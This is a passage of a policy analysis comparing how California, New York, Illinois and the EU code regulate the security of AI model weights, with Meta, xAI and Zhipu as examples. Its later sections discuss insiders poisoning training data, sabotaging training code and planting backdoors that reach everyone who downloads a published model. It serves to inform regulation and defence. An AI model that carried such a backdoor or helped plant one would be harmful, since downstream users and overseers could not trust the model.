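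Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, including unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury. This rule covers published weights too, so if an insider replaced a published file with an altered one and somebody was hurt as a result, the developer would have to report it. A leak that has not yet hurt anyone falls outside that definition, however dangerous the model. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, whether or not anyone is injured.

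California also asks developers how they manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, whether or not those models are published. Every three months they must send a state office a summary of any assessment of those risks. Of the requirements in these laws, this comes closest to a check on what insiders do with company computing power, but its scope is narrow. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". An executive who closely supervised thousands of copies of a model while they attacked a government's computers would seem to fall outside that definition.

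New York's law largely copies California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the framework requirements came from there, and the clause on unreleased weights is identical. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and breaking a promise in the developer's own framework counts as a violation.

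These provisions create conflicting incentives. A company that promises that no more than 20 people can copy its weights risks a fine if it authorises a 21st, whereas promising only "appropriate access controls" carries very little risk. The requirement for detail is meant to prevent such vague promises, but its effect will depend on how much detail the state demands.

New York has not yet begun to enforce its law. The New York State Senate says the law comes into force on 1 January 2027, and developers must register by the same day. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported in November that the law was taking effect, but only the registration website opened that month. California's law has applied since January 2026.

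Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. It was the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits could matter more than the law's wording, because without them outsiders have only the company's description of its security. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement in January 2028.

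All three laws could face federal challenges. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a light national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that New York's and California's laws could conflict with the order.

### Where the wording probably came from

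The states probably took the word "unreleased" from promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from hackers and insiders, to give access only to people whose jobs required it, and to set up a programme to detect insider threats.

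Meta signed this commitment five months after it began sending LLaMA's weights to researchers. The commitment applied to "unreleased" weights, so a company could promise strict security for the models it kept and still give others away.

The promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. They also treated weights mainly as valuable property. The companies agreed to protect weights like their most important trade secrets and to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", but the promises did not address tampering. When California turned the promise into law two years later, it added "modification" but still covered only "unreleased" weights, a limit that suits theft much better than tampering. That may be how American law came to cover alteration only until publication.

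However, California's law isn't meant to protect the company's value. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a fall in share value doesn't count as damage to property, so a leak that only made Meta's investors poorer would not be a catastrophe under the law.

### Whether a model is released if nobody can download it

California and New York require developers such as Meta to explain how they protect unreleased model weights, but neither state defines "unreleased". Anyone can pay to use Muse Wonder, the closed model that Meta launched in October 2026, but nobody outside Meta can download it. If offering a model to customers counts as releasing its weights, Meta no longer has to explain how it protects Muse Wonder's, but it still does if only publishing them counts.

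The California law gives some support to the first reading. Whenever a developer makes a new model available to others, even as a service, it must publish a report that includes the model's "release date". That part of the law therefore treats a model that people can only use online as released. Companies use the word just as loosely. Meta's 2025 safety framework counts "closed deployment", meaning use inside the company or in its products, as a form of release.

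The second reading is still much better. The law refers to unreleased weights, and a company that offers a model as a service has released the model but not its weights. The White House document makes the same distinction. It calls GPT-4 and Claude 2 released models, although their weights were private, and by "unsanctioned release" of weights it can only mean a leak. The first reading would also give a strange result, because a company's duty to explain how it guards its best models would end when it released them as a service, which is when criminals could first learn what the models can do. No court seems to have ruled on the point.

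The EU code avoids this problem by referring to weights that are publicly available for download, but it doesn't specify who has to make them available. Read literally, the code would end the company's duty to guard Muse Wonder if an employee posted it on a public website, which is the kind of leak the duty is meant to prevent. Guarding a file that everyone has would achieve nothing, though, and the company would still have to report the breach. A leaked model could also exempt weaker models at other companies, since the exemption depends only on whether a better model is public, not on how it became public.

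Assuming that each developer and model is within the scope of the rules, they would apply roughly like this:

| Weights | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint in training that is still weaker than a public model | Exempt | Covered |
| A closed model available as a service, such as Muse Wonder | Covered, unless a public model is more capable | Probably covered |
| Weights sent only to approved researchers, as with LLaMA in 2023 | Covered, unless a public model is more capable | Unclear |
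| An unpublished helpful-only version of a published model | Probably covered, unless a public model is more capable | Probably covered |
| A published model, such as Muse Spark Open | Not covered | Not covered |

It is uncertain whether the security requirements cover the helpful-only version, because a developer could argue that it has already released "the model". The EU code's glossary makes that argument difficult. Under the glossary, one model can have many versions, including some with few or no safeguards, and "model" refers to whichever versions the context requires. Since the requirements are meant to prevent leaks, it would be natural to treat each set of weights separately.

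### What Meta has promised

Meta's own policy in 2025 also made security depend on release. Meta (2025) sorted its most advanced models into three levels of risk in version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework:

| Risk level | What Meta does with the model | Who can reach it, and how Meta protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stops development | A small number of experts, with protection against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
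| High | Does not release it | A core research team, with protection against hacking and theft |
| Moderate | Releases it | Depends on the release strategy |

A model is critical if it would enable a catastrophe that could not happen without it, and high-risk if it would significantly help someone cause one. The framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

This is a sensible policy for models that Meta has already tested. It restricts access to the dangerous ones and doesn't waste effort protecting files that everyone will soon have. But it has no rule for who may access a model before Meta knows its risk level. Meta tests an early checkpoint and usually tests again towards the end of training, so a model can become dangerous between the two tests while many people have access to it. A developer can still decide against release only if the weights stay secure during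 that period.

The framework also covers only secrecy. In it, Meta promises protection against hacking and theft but doesn't mention staff who might alter a model or any record of what staff use models for. For a model at the moderate level, the only kind Meta planned to publish, "depends on the release strategy" could mean almost anything, so a regulator could hardly accuse Meta of breaking that promise.

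In April 2026 Meta issued a new policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and a safety report on the first closed Muse Spark. The report was more specific about security. It mentioned a central inventory of weights, much like the register in the EU code that Meta had refused to sign, but Meta still did not disclose how many employees could read or change the weights.

California's law may explain why Meta disclosed more about its security once it had a closed flagship to protect. The law came into force in January 2026, three months before Muse Spark's launch, and requires large developers to describe their security whether their models are open or closed. Meta would probably have had to disclose something even if it had planned to publish every model.

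How Meta describes the security of its open models would be better evidence. If its promised evaluation report on Muse Spark Open explains who could copy or change the weights before release, Meta presumably sees access controls as part of developing any advanced model. If only its reports on closed models cover the subject, Meta more likely sees the controls as a way to protect its sales and the safeguards on its service.

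### xAI and Zhipu

Two other developers that publish weights, xAI and Zhipu, have made very different kinds of commitment. By signing the EU chapter, xAI committed to the register of copies, the background checks and the other measures, or to equivalents. These measures suit xAI because it keeps each model private for about a year. It published Grok 2.5 a few weeks after saying it would sign, which ended any duty to guard that model but not any duty to guard Grok 4. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, has not signed. It has described measures to its shareholders that cover staff access and include drills for tampering with core data, a danger that Meta's 2025 framework leaves out. But no regulator holds Zhipu to what it tells shareholders about staff access, as New York will hold companies to their frameworks. The public cannot learn from either company's commitment how many people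 can copy a model.

### What the rules leave out

None of these rules specifically requires a developer to protect a published file from alteration. European security duties end when the public can download the weights, and the security provisions in the American laws cover only unreleased weights. Yet an altered file on the official page can harm everyone who downloads it afterwards. After release, companies that follow the EU code must still assess a model's risks while it is on the market and report serious incidents, and California requires a report if tampering with weights leads to injury. These duties mostly help after something has gone wrong, and they don't require a company to sign its files, have a second person approve an upload or cancel a former employee's access tokens.

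The simplest remedy would be to end the two duties at different times. A developer could stop guarding weights against copying when it publishes them, and stop guarding the official copy against alteration when it no longer offers it for download. The second duty would take very little work, because it involves a few people and one download page.

For the period before publication, the EU code aims to reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's training and use, but the only measure it lists for this is checking the training data. That check would not have revealed the code that ByteDance said its intern had written and altered. It may also miss poisoned documents, if a few hundred are enough to corrupt a model. The requirement to authorise each person who can reach the weights helps somewhat, but someone can ruin a model by changing the training software without opening the weights file.

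The rules also contain little about keeping training methods secret. California defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts, which excludes code, data and know-how. This exclusion is probably right for most methods, because forcing companies to compartmentalize their researchers' knowledge could badly damage research. But a developer could discover an inexpensive way to make public models much more dangerous and let every employee take the details home without breaking the clauses on weights.

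The European exemption covers more models each time someone publishes the weights of a better one, and public models trail the best closed ones by only months. A company whose models stay less capable than the public ones may never have to meet the code's security commitment.

For theft, this is reasonable if the comparison covers dangerous skills as well as general ability. The code leaves this unclear because the exemption refers only to a model's "capabilities" being inferior. A company might therefore claim it for a model that is worse overall but better at designing viruses. Elsewhere, the code requires a company to compare scores on both general ability and the particular danger before it can use a safer model as a reference and skip some tests. The same comparison would work for the exemption.

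The exemption causes a bigger problem with tampering because it removes the whole security commitment, including background checks and training-data checks. If Meta had signed the code, it could have claimed the exemption for Muse Spark 1.2 for nearly all the weeks it kept that model private after launch. A backdoor planted in those weeks would still have reached everyone who downloaded Muse Spark Open.

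Even the strongest models may be exempt for part of their training. The code compares individual versions of models, and an early checkpoint of a model that will later be the strongest is weaker than models people can already download. Read literally, the code requires the company to start protecting the model only when it overtakes those models, perhaps weeks into training. An insider could poison the training data before then, and the poisoning would still affect the finished model. The drafters could fix this by limiting the exemption to the measures against copying and applying the measures against tampering from the first day of training to any model the company intends other people to use.
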